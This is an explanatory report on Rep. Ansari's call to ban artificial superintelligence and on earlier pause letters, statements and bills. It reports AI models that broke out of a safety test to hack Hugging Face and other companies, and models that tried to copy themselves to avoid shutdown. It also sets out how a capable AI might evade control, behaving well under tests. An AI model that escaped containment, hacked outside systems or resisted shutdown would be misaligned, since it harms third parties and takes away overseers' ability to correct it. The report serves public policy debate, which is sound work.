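# Rep. Yassamin Ansari's Call to Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Its Precedents

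## What Ansari asked for

Artificial superintelligence usually means a hypothetical AI system that would greatly exceed human ability in nearly every kind of thinking. Proposals to ban building one reached legislatures in 2026. That September, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom that seek such a ban. Two months later, Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat who has represented part of Phoenix, Arizona, in the House of Representatives since January 2025, urged her party to pursue a ban as soon as it held power.

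### The post of 4 November

Ansari made her demand in one sentence on X on 4 November 2026, the day after midterm elections in which Democrats won both the House and the Senate from the Republicans. She wrote that the top of the "Democratic agenda on day 1" should be "a pause on advanced AI development", then "regulation of this out of control industry", and "a ban on artificial superintelligence". Tom's Hardware printed the text a day later in *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep*. "Day 1" presumably means the day in January 2027 when the new Congress first sits, though Ansari did not say so.

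The election on 3 November is weak evidence that voters support the ban on superintelligence Ansari wanted. Voters also decided local questions about AI data centers, the warehouses of computers on which companies train and run their models, and Tom's Hardware reported that majorities voted against the projects. The same article cautioned that much of this anger concerns electricity bills, noise and the other burdens of living near a data center. Candidates of both parties had embraced a "pause" on data centers during the campaign, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026), but that is different from a pause on developing AI models.

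Democrats also had not agreed on an AI agenda that Ansari could restate. In June, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a divided party, with some members looking for compromise and others for sweeping rules. Rep. Sam Liccardo of California had already given nearly the opposite advice about what Democrats should do if they won. "No amount of regulation will stop AI development," Liccardo wrote in February, in an opinion article that the Office of Rep. Liccardo posted as *Congress Shouldn’t Stop AI Innovation* (2026). He added that if America slowed down, China would write the rules. So Ansari was trying to set the party's agenda, on the first day that it was worth trying.

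### What the words mean

Companies make modern AI models by *training* them. A program runs large amounts of text and other data through a model and gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its outputs score well on a measure the engineers chose. The engineers also choose the data and the amount of computing power, but they do not write the model's behavior line by line, and they can explain only part of how the finished numbers produce it. *Frontier models* are the most capable models at a given time, and only a few companies can afford to train them.

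*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, means AI that roughly equals human ability across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence exceeds that level. In late September, Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) called both theoretical, but some people in the industry would no longer say that about AGI. When OpenAI released its Astra model on 3 September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If Brockman is right, superintelligence is the threshold that matters now, but there is no agreed test for whether a system has reached either level.

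The case for expecting such a system to escape human control begins with training. Engineers reward behavior but cannot install a purpose directly, so a model can pick up an aim that matches what they wanted in every situation they tried and differs from it in others. The next step is that almost any aim is easier to achieve for a system that stays switched on and has money, computing power and access to other machines. A system that plans well enough would then have reason to avoid being shut down, whatever its aim and even if it bore no malice.

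None of this matters much with a weak system, because people notice the misbehavior and retrain the model. But a system that plans better than the people watching it might behave well whenever it detected a test, or find security holes they had missed. If it also did much of the work of designing its successor, this gap in ability could widen before anyone understood the first version. Sen. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who is the best-known American advocate of a ban, raised this worry with the Associated Press. He asked whether people really want a superintelligence that "could act independently of human control", as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

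There is some evidence for the early steps. In August 2026 Rep. Greg Casar of Texas, who leads the Congressional Progressive Caucus, organized letters from members of Congress to two leading AI companies about security incidents. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Press Releases*, one of OpenAI's frontier models had used a security flaw to get onto the internet without permission and then broken into another organization's systems. Anthropic had disclosed three incidents in which its models hacked outside companies without Anthropic's knowledge. In these incidents, models crossed limits their makers had set, and Anthropic found out only afterwards. The argument also needs a later step, in which a model pursues a lasting aim of its own against people trying to stop it, and these incidents don't show that.

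People who work on the technology disagree about how likely the later step is. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke only for himself, called an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present course, in a statement that Cappelletti quoted. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank in Washington, told House members in April, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but also asked for substantial federal funding for safety research because people need to know much more about how the models work. Scholz and Atkinson would presumably agree that nobody can yet inspect a trained model and certify what it will do. Much of the case for a ban depends on that still being true when superintelligence is built.

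### A pause, regulation and a ban

Ansari put three different measures in one sentence, and people often confuse them. A pause stops development until a set date or event. Regulation allows development under conditions, such as safety tests or government approval before release. A ban forbids one kind of system but does not by itself restrict others.

Someone can want one of these and reject another. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he still thinks so. He can also see the case for a temporary pause, even one lasting years, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) he rejects a ban that is "permanent" and "unilateral". Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, proposed a federal AI regulator like the Food and Drug Administration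 in July. By September, Common Dreams reported, he had decided that this did not go far enough and backed a pause.

Asking for all three still makes sense, because each leaves a gap that another fills. If a pause ends before rules are in place, companies resume where they left off. A regulator with no ban to enforce might one day license a superintelligence if a company met its conditions. A ban without a pause would let companies keep improving frontier models up to the banned level, and a company may not know whether a model has reached that level until it has finished training it.

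Pauses, bans and regulations can also overlap. A pause that lasts until some event works as a ban if the event never happens, while a ban that lifts once certain conditions are met is really a long pause. Rules too strict for any company to meet also amount to a ban. In practice, the difference between these measures therefore depends on the terms for ending each one.

Ansari supplied none of that. She did not define superintelligence or say how advanced an AI system must be for the pause to apply. She gave no date or event that would end the pause. She did not say whether the ban should be permanent or should lift when scientists judge the technology safe, though that is exactly where someone like Marcus stops agreeing. The text of the post contains no penalty or bill name. It would be unfair to expect these details in a one-sentence post written the day after an election, but without them,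 a reader who agrees with the post still can't tell what law Ansari would vote for.

### Her earlier record on AI

Before the election, Ansari had spoken about AI mostly in terms of harms that were already visible. On 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable called "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with company executives and academics. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an account posted by the Office of Rep. Dave Min, lists Ansari's concerns as the Trump administration's use of AI in the war with Iran, the energy AI consumes and what that might do to the climate.

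Other members raised extinction, or something close to it, at the same meeting. Rep. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the panel whether the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Atkinson's remark about AI not killing anyone was part of this discussion. Rep. Maxwell Frost of Florida, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, doubted that Congress would put sensible limits in place before it was too late. So Ansari had heard the argument about catastrophe seven months before her post, though the account does not record her joining in.

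By September Ansari was asking for international regulation of AI. *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026) reported on 14 September that House Democrats were circulating a letter by Ansari to President Trump, which urged his administration to "lead a coordinated international effort" toward a global framework for AI's development. Trump was unlikely to agree. Roll Call reported that at the United Nations eight days later he again opposed what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and said of the contest with China that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". As far as anyone has said, he was not answering Ansari's letter, but he was describing superintelligence, which she would ask Congress to ban, as the prize in that contest.

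Neither her reported concerns in April nor the passage that Gold quoted from the letter touches on superintelligence, so they do not explain how she came to want a ban. Her post does not quite explain it either. She describes the industry as "out of control", which could mean that the law does not restrain AI companies, a complaint that could apply to any industry. She could also be alluding to machines that nobody can control. She does not appear to have published a longer statement since.

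### How the post became attached to a bill

A bill with the same three aims already existed by November. Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and published it on 23 September. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders described a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI that would last until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, opens with the ban, the pause and the new agency.

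Ansari did not mention the Sanders and Casar bill, but others soon connected her call to it. On 5 November Coin Bureau, a cryptocurrency outlet, quoted her on X and told its followers that Sanders and Casar had introduced "a bill that would do exactly that". An investment blog copied the item within hours. Coin Bureau had written that Democrats "face a push" for a ban, but the blog's headline, *Democrats are pushing to put America’s AI industry under federal control* (Mark, 2026), attributed the push to the party.

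Ansari probably had the Sanders–Casar bill in mind. She called for a pause, a regulator and a ban on superintelligence, an unusual combination that the bill had put before Congress six weeks earlier. Her wording also resembles the campaign's. Food & Water Watch's petition *Congress*, which asks members to sponsor the bill and gives its numbers as H.R. 10538 and S. 5493, likewise begins by calling the AI industry "out of control". But these similarities are the only evidence, and she could have cited the bill by number if she had wanted to endorse it.

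It is unclear whether Ansari is a cosponsor. The notice of the bill's introduction from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar lists only Casar and Sanders, but others may have signed on afterwards. The safe reading is that Ansari endorsed the bill's three aims, with no public record of her endorsing its terms. The difference matters most for the detail that made the headlines, a prison sentence of up to 20 years for some violators. Both Coin Bureau and the blog put that figure beside her name, although she had proposed no punishment.

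## How the demand compares with earlier public calls

Before Ansari's demand, AI researchers, campaigners and celebrities had signed a series of calls for pauses and bans, beginning in March 2023. Several were more specific than hers about how long a halt should last or what would end it, and enough time has passed to see their results.

### The pause letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model open to the public, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signers called on "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, the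 signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium.

The letter also described work to be done during those months. Labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules, independent auditors would check compliance, and any system that followed the rules should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Meanwhile, developers would help governments create AI regulators, track large pools of computing power and settle who is liable for harm. Other AI research could continue. The letter did not require any of this work to be finished before the pause ended, though the words "at least" allowed for an extension.

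Kahn (2023) reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* that the letter had more than 1,100 signers within a week, including Elon Musk and the Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak. Computing's *1000 researchers, CEOs* also listed the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang and some engineers at DeepMind. The total later passed 30,000, but it counts everyone who filled in a form on the institute's website, so it is weak evidence of expert opinion. Pranksters had also added false names before the official launch, and the institute had to tighten its checks.

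The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose cooperation the pause needed most, did not sign the letter calling for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligence for two decades, refused to sign because the letter asked for too little, as he wrote in *Time*.

Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers whose work the letter cited. Its first footnote lists *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others on the harms of large language models. Within days, these researchers objected that the letter fed the industry's hype about powerful machine minds and neglected the people AI was already hurting. The organizers answered complaints of this kind in the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). They conceded that they might be wrong about how soon AGI would arrive,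 but thought the consequences too large to ignore if they were right. They also called discrimination, misinformation and lost jobs "deeply concerning" and pointed to laws on such harms that they had supported. That is a fair answer to the charge of indifference, but it doesn't really address the worry that a dramatic letter would draw attention away from those harms.

A more practical objection was that nobody knew what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant. The institute suggested using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, as a stand-in for power. A pause could then cover every training run above some total. But OpenAI had not published the figure for GPT-4, so its competitors could not have known whether their own training runs exceeded it.

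Critics also asked whether a pause would let other countries catch up. The institute replied that six months was too short for that, but admitted in the same document that the safety and governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Someone who wants a ban with no end date, as Ansari may, cannot use this reply, because an open-ended halt would give rivals enough time to catch up. The institute also argued that nobody "wins" by building a system that might be uncontrollable. Supporters of an open-ended ban can still use that argument, but it works only if rival countries believe it too.

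No leading lab adopted the pause, and Musk founded a competing AI company, xAI, the same year. In the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), executive director Anthony Aguirre complained that AI companies were "unable or unwilling" to say when they might slow down. Governments had reacted more. The institute credited the letter with starting a worldwide conversation and listed later developments, including congressional hearings, emergency meetings at the White House and a tougher draft of the European Union's AI law. Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, was less impressed, saying that "no new laws have passed."

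The letter contributed only a little to the EU's adoption of its AI Act in 2024. The Act was already in draft in March 2023, when the institute listed it among the measures it supported, and it regulates AI without pausing development. By September 2023 the institute itself was mostly asking for regulation. It wanted companies to register large stocks of computing power, undergo audits and get a license before deploying a powerful system.

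### The extinction statement of May 2023

Two months after the pause letter, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research nonprofit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The signers said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not ask for a pause, ban or law, or address anyone in particular.

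The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was kept short on purpose. On an earlier version of its page, the organizers explained that people find it hard to voice concern about the worst risks, and that they wanted to "open up discussion". They also hoped to create common knowledge, so that experts who worried about these risks would know how many others did, and know that everyone else knew it too. Researchers who had kept quiet for fear of looking like cranks would then have less reason to stay silent.

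The sentence contained no demands, so people who had no intention of stopping could easily sign it. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed and went on training larger models. This was consistent if they believed someone less careful would otherwise build the same thing. Their signatures are therefore evidence of how seriously they took the danger, but not that they would accept a ban.

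The 2023 statement called for no law or pause, so it can't be faulted for producing neither. It did influence later arguments. When the computer scientist Stuart Russell defended a prohibition in 2025, he described superintelligence as a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction. Three of the leading developers had acknowledged that possibility by signing the statement. Ansari's post is almost the reverse of the statement, since it makes three demands and gives hardly any reason for them.

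### Authors and groups that wanted a ban

Yudkowsky cofounded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organization in Berkeley that studied how to control a superintelligence and concluded that nobody would work it out in time. In a *Time* article on why he had not signed the pause letter, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs. In September 2025, he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

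In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would pursue aims its makers never chose and kill everyone in the process, whichever company or country built it. If they are right, a ban in one country would only change where the disaster starts. They therefore wanted governments to act together and place AI chips under international monitoring. Readers who put the danger at, say, 10 percent could still favor a ban, but they would have more reason to ask what the world would give up and what would justify lifting the ban.

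ControlAI, a campaign group founded by Andrea Miotti, also wanted to stop superintelligence, but for a set period. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and coauthors, proposed measures meant to keep anyone from developing it for 20 years. In that time, governments would build international institutions and scientists would work toward AI whose behavior they could predict. The 2023 letter had asked for a six-month pause, so people in the same broad movement seem to have judged the size of the task differently.

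These groups also joined calls that asked for less. MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, as did Miotti and Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US. That call, also from September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. Jie Tang, the founder of the Chinese AI developer Z.ai, also signed it, probably because a company can accept a list of forbidden behaviors and still build more capable models.

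### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute published another statement on 22 October 2025, and its text is the closest to Ansari's third demand. The signers called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which they understood as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. They did not want anyone to lift it until scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there was also "strong public buy-in". The wording comes from the institute's launch announcement, which its website now dates to March 2026 (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

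The prohibition must stay until both conditions hold, and the text does not require anyone to lift it then. The first condition is demanding because "will be done safely" is a prediction about what real companies would do. A proof that safe superintelligence is possible would not be enough if scientists expected the builders to cut corners. The text does not say who would judge whether a consensus exists, or whether public buy-in means a vote, an opinion poll or something else.

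The signers were a more varied group than in 2023. Wozniak, Russell and Yoshua Bengio had already signed the pause letter. Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, had also advised on its drafting. They were joined this time by Geoffrey Hinton, another of the founders, Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Others included Prince Harry, five Nobel laureates, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had led the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

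Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* reported that more than 800 public figures had signed at the launch. The Future of Life Institute reported over 15,000 signatures the same day, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* soon put the total above 50,000. The institute's list of open letters now shows 134,015 signatures, about four times the pause letter's total.

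None of the prominent signers the institute advertised headed a leading AI company, but at least one signer sat in Congress. *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, collects signers' comments, including one from Rep. Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, who wrote that developers and policymakers "must consider the potential danger" of superintelligence. His comment is milder than the statement he signed. Soares would have written a different statement, but he signed because he did not want small differences to keep allies apart.

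The launch announcement contains two incompatible accounts of what people were signing. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "experts want to ban it". Russell said in the same document that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a demand for adequate safety measures before anyone goes ahead, much as a regulator might require of a new drug. The statement's wording supports both readings, because it would amount to a safety standard with a short wait if scientists are close to agreeing on how to control a superintelligence, and to a permanent ban if they never agree.

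The obvious complaint about such a text is that it names no government, agency or penalty, and so leaves others to work out the policy. Mowshowitz replied that a statement of this kind need not ask for any particular policy in the short term. That seems right for a petition, which is meant to show that very different people want the same outcome, and more detail would probably have shrunk the coalition. The reply is much less help to a legislator, who has to specify those details.

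No leading lab appears to have stopped work because of the statement, and no government has yet banned superintelligence. Within a year, however, bills to ban it had reached Congress and the British Parliament. The statement may have helped, but by then MIRI, ControlAI and others had also been campaigning, and AI models had become more alarming.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

In March 2026 the institute and dozens of other organizations included the prohibition in a longer list of principles, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). Its endorsers include ControlAI and Pause AI, but also the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. A petition page that carries the text, Stop the Race to Replace Humans' *Say No To Reckless AI*, has the same two conditions for allowing superintelligence, with one word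 changed. The scientific consensus now has to be that it "can be done" safely, where the 2025 wording was "will be done". Taken literally, this is easier to satisfy, because a convincing demonstration in one careful laboratory might be enough. Nobody seems to have announced the change as a concession, and it may be accidental, but in a statute the two wordings could lead to different decisions.

Other parts of the declaration would restrict AI development sooner, because they would apply to systems well short of superintelligence. Its endorsers want every powerful system to have an off-switch, and they oppose systems that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement or resist being shut down.

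The institute then hosted the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September 2026. Several hundred people attended, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026), and the main attraction was Sanders and Bannon at the same event. Sanders told the audience that when "you are racing towards a cliff, you hit the brakes". He asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at their summit the following week, under which both countries would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Casar also spoke, and his line "we all still inhabit this small planet", quoted in Common Dreams' *'End the AI Arms Race,' Casar Says at Pro-Human Assembly* (2026), adapts one from the 1963 address in which John F. Kennedy announced talks with the Soviet Union on a nuclear test ban.

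Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*, took the meeting as a sign that AI is scrambling traditional alliances. Sanders and Bannon share the alarm but agree much less on remedies. Bannon thought Congress too slow to pass anything and wanted executive action. He also wanted to cut China off from American chips, which fits poorly with the negotiation Sanders had in mind unless the chips are meant as a bargaining tool. Javaid and Huo (2026), in *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI*, wrote that the two men's policy proposals "are far apart". Both could sign a one-sentence call for a prohibition, but it is harder to imagine a bill that both would support.

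The Assembly had some quick results, at least in Washington. Sen. Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts backed a pause on advanced AI the next day, and Sanders and Casar published the text of their bill eight days after the event. World leaders then took up the subject at the United Nations. In *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), the institute's head welcomed the leaders' calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building" but wanted practical solutions. He had said much the same about the companies in 2023.

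The companies had changed their tone since 2023, when the pause letter's organizers could only say they believed the labs would like a pause but felt too much competitive pressure to take one. By the time of the Assembly, AI chief executives were publicly calling for a slowdown while Trump wanted to accelerate, CBS News' *In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon* reported. OpenAI had nevertheless released Astra 12 days earlier. An executive can sincerely want a collective slowdown and still refuse to slow down alone, which is a reason to think that voluntary calls addressed to the labs will keep failing.

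Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a petition aimed at a younger audience and promoted by popular YouTube creators, appeared the same year. It asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements" but sets no speed or end date and does not mention a ban. The Center for AI Safety, which had asked for no policy in 2023, promised to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

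### The calls side by side

The table compares the main texts with Ansari's post. A text marked "None stated" does not mention an exit, but it does not rule one out either.

| Call | Object | Duration | Exit condition | Addressee | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, pause letter, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | None stated | All AI labs, with governments to step in if they failed | None |
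| Center for AI Safety, extinction statement, May 2023 | No activity named | Does not apply | Does not apply | Nobody named | None |
| Future of Life Institute, Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | At least until both conditions hold | Scientific consensus that it will be done safely, and public buy-in | Nobody named | None |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, March 2026 | Developing superintelligence | Until both conditions hold | Scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and public buy-in | Governments and technology companies | None |
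| Sanders and Casar, bill, September 2026 | Superintelligence (ban) and advanced AI (pause) | Ban permanent, pause temporary | For the pause only: a working regulator with clear rules | Any person or company | Binding if it becomes law |
| Ansari, post, November 2026 | Superintelligence (ban) and advanced AI (pause) | None stated | None stated | The Democratic Party in the new Congress | None |

The 2023 letter called only for a pause, while Ansari also wants a ban. The more important difference is that the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on the same technology, describes the conditions under which its signers might change their minds. Ansari names no such conditions, so her ban could be either permanent or conditional.

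A missing exit condition matters more in a law than in a petition, though perhaps less than it first appears, because a later Congress and president can repeal even a "permanent" ban. An exit condition changes whom a company must convince. If a company believed it had found a reliable way to control a superintelligence, it would have to persuade Congress to pass a new law under a ban with no exit. Under a conditional ban, it would have to persuade whoever the law named as judge, such as an agency or a panel of scientists, and Congress would not need to act.

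Neither arrangement is clearly safer. A regulator might give way to an industry it deals with every day, and scientists with company salaries or shares would have a conflict of interest in judging whether a consensus exists. But a vote to repeal is at best a rough version of the public buy-in that the 2025 signers wanted. It requires no scientific agreement, and Congress could vote during a panic about China.

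The silence also limits how much support Ansari can claim from the earlier calls. People who signed the 2025 statement accepted a prohibition that could be lifted, and Russell, at least, did not think he was asking for a ban. Marcus signed the pause letter but later rejected the permanent ban in the Sanders–Casar bill. Yudkowsky thought even an open-ended American ban would be too little. Many of the 134,015 people on the institute's list may well support Ansari's demand, but their signatures do not show that they do.

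## Choosing a ban over weaker measures

A legislator who shares Ansari's worry about AI has alternatives to a ban. By the end of October 2026, members of Congress had proposed an off-switch for powerful models, security standards for AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own), compulsory testing and a halt to new data centers. Anthropic was also circulating a draft bill. Most of these measures would cost the industry less than a ban and would probably be easier to pass. Supporters of a ban therefore have to show both that superintelligence is dangerous and that the milder laws would fail.

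### The case for a ban

Sanders and Casar base much of their case on what AI companies have said about themselves. Sanders told reporters, on a call that Roll Call covered, that if the industry's leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced. Sam Altman came fairly close to admitting this in the week the bill was announced. According to Common Dreams, he said OpenAI had "needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security" (alignment means making a model's aims match what people intend). This is milder than the admission Sanders described, because a company can fall behind on safety without losing control. But OpenAI released Astra the same week, so it had not taken the extra time.

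The sponsors also point to AI companies' own safety promises. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders quoted Anthropic's 2023 commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if the technology advanced faster than its safeguards. In 2025 Meta said it would "stop development" of systems it could not operate safely, and OpenAI said it would "halt further development" of such systems. Sanders and Casar complain that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. Each company decides for itself when its promise applies, and could answer, perhaps correctly, that its models have not yet reached that point. Casar said that relying on a firm's own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

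The OpenAI breach that Casar raised in his letters also set off most of the bills of 2026. In July, more than a thousand of the company's agents left a safety test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice, according to Sanders's office. The delay probably matters more to the argument than the break-in, since nobody can stop a system without knowing that it is misbehaving. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP behind the British bill, cited the incident in an article for PoliticsHome and warned of "an early warning shot".

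All this supports doing something, but not yet a ban, because an agency with real powers could also hold companies to their promises. To justify a ban, the sponsors also need Sobel's claim in Parliament that "no company, government or individual knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control" (reported in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). If Sobel is right, a regulator could not license superintelligence safely, because nobody could write the safety standard for companies to meet.

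### Objections and replies

Daniel Castro is president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), the think tank that Robert Atkinson founded. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Castro called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable systems could speed up medical research, make workers more productive and lower costs for families.

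Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and that he is excited about possible "medical breakthroughs". This defends the ban itself well, since nobody yet has a superintelligence to give up. It is a weaker defense of the pause, which would hold back the next general-purpose models, and Castro was objecting to "a sweeping ban on future advances". Casar's reply also omits a drawback of the ban. If scientists could make a superintelligence safe, and it could cure diseases that they cannot, then a ban would leave people to die of those diseases in the meantime. A conditional ban would delay the cures, while a permanent one would prevent them unless Congress changed its mind.

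Castro also argued that AI's benefits are "already tangible, while many of the most dire risks remain speculative". This compares the benefits of present models with the risks of future ones, but the benefits of superintelligence are speculative too. Supporters of a ban can add that the first conclusive proof of the danger might be the catastrophe itself. People could use that argument against almost any invention, so its strength depends largely on how likely the catastrophe is. A bill that Sanders introduced in March quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will wipe out humanity. That estimate didn't come from an experiment and could easily be wrong, but even a tenth of it would be a very large risk for a government to accept.

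Critics complained in 2023 that talk of catastrophe was hype for the industry, and Axios noted that the complaint came up again in September. It fits the companies' motives better than those of Sanders, who wants to ban their most ambitious product.

The objection about China is harder to answer. "China will not stop developing advanced AI simply because the United States does," Castro said, and a Chinese lead would weaken American security without removing the danger. Sanders replied by comparing the situation to the Cold War, telling Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan was "smart enough" to negotiate a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. "I think we can do that again now," Sanders said. But Reagan did not scrap American missiles before the talks began, whereas the pause would bind American companies whether or not China agreed. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech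 industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement.

The objection is weaker against a ban on superintelligence alone. A lead in ordinary advanced AI has commercial and military value, but if Sobel's premise is true, nobody wins a race to superintelligence, as the pause letter's organizers said. This argument will not persuade an opponent who thinks China would manage to control superintelligence.

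Someone could accept everything the sponsors say about the July breach and still conclude that companies need better security rather than a ban. Castro wanted safety research, testing and security work to continue "alongside the development of increasingly capable AI". Engineers have dealt with most faulty technology this way, and it may well be enough for present agents. The sponsors' best reply is that security has to improve at least as fast as the models do, and Altman's remark suggests that at OpenAI it had not. More capable models are also better at finding vulnerabilities that the security team missed. Neither side can prove its case from the breach, because containment failed but people did eventually stop the system.

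Some groups that take superintelligence seriously want measures milder than a ban. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, gave Sanders and Casar credit for pushing Congress to act but called for "a more measured approach". His group has endorsed two of the alternatives.

### Off-switches and security standards

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House on 23 July 2026. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, to report incidents and to preserve the records, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). The secretary of homeland security, after consulting two other officials, could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic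 harm. The government now has to improvise. When the hacking abilities of two Anthropic models alarmed the Commerce Department, the department used an export law to shut them down, which Lieu's office called awkward.

The bill's supporters want different things from it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast", and expects companies with reliable controls to ship products sooner. Sanders also uses the brake metaphor, but he wants AI development to slow down. ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute endorsed the bill while campaigning for a ban. ControlAI's Connor Leahy called the bill "a great step in the right direction" but said the risk of extinction needs more work.

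An off-switch works only on the copies of a model that its developer controls. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another supporter, pointed out that advanced models in tests had tried to copy themselves onto outside servers to avoid being shut down. If a superintelligence succeeded, an order for its developer to shut it down would come too late. The switch is therefore most useful against systems that are dangerous but not clever enough to get around it, which may describe every current system.

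The Stop Rogue AI Act is more modest. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, wrote it to help organizations find AI agents inside their networks. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) said they were introducing it on 3 September, while the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) gives the date as 9 September. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency that writes technical standards, would publish guidance on listing every agent in a network, verifying who built it, monitoring what it does and cutting off its access. Federal agencies and their contractors would have to apply these safeguards when they buy and use agents, but the guidance would be voluntary for everyone else.

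Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox support the bill. They sell security or internet services, so they would presumably gain customers under it. That doesn't make the bill a bad idea, and better monitoring might have helped Hugging Face spot the intruders sooner. But the bill is meant to protect the organizations that agents might enter, and it would not limit the models a company may train.

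### Testing and court orders

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. The bill would give the Energy Department 90 days from enactment to set up a testing program and would require developers of advanced AI systems to take part. On request, they would have to hand over code, training data and the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who refused, or who released a system without taking part, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

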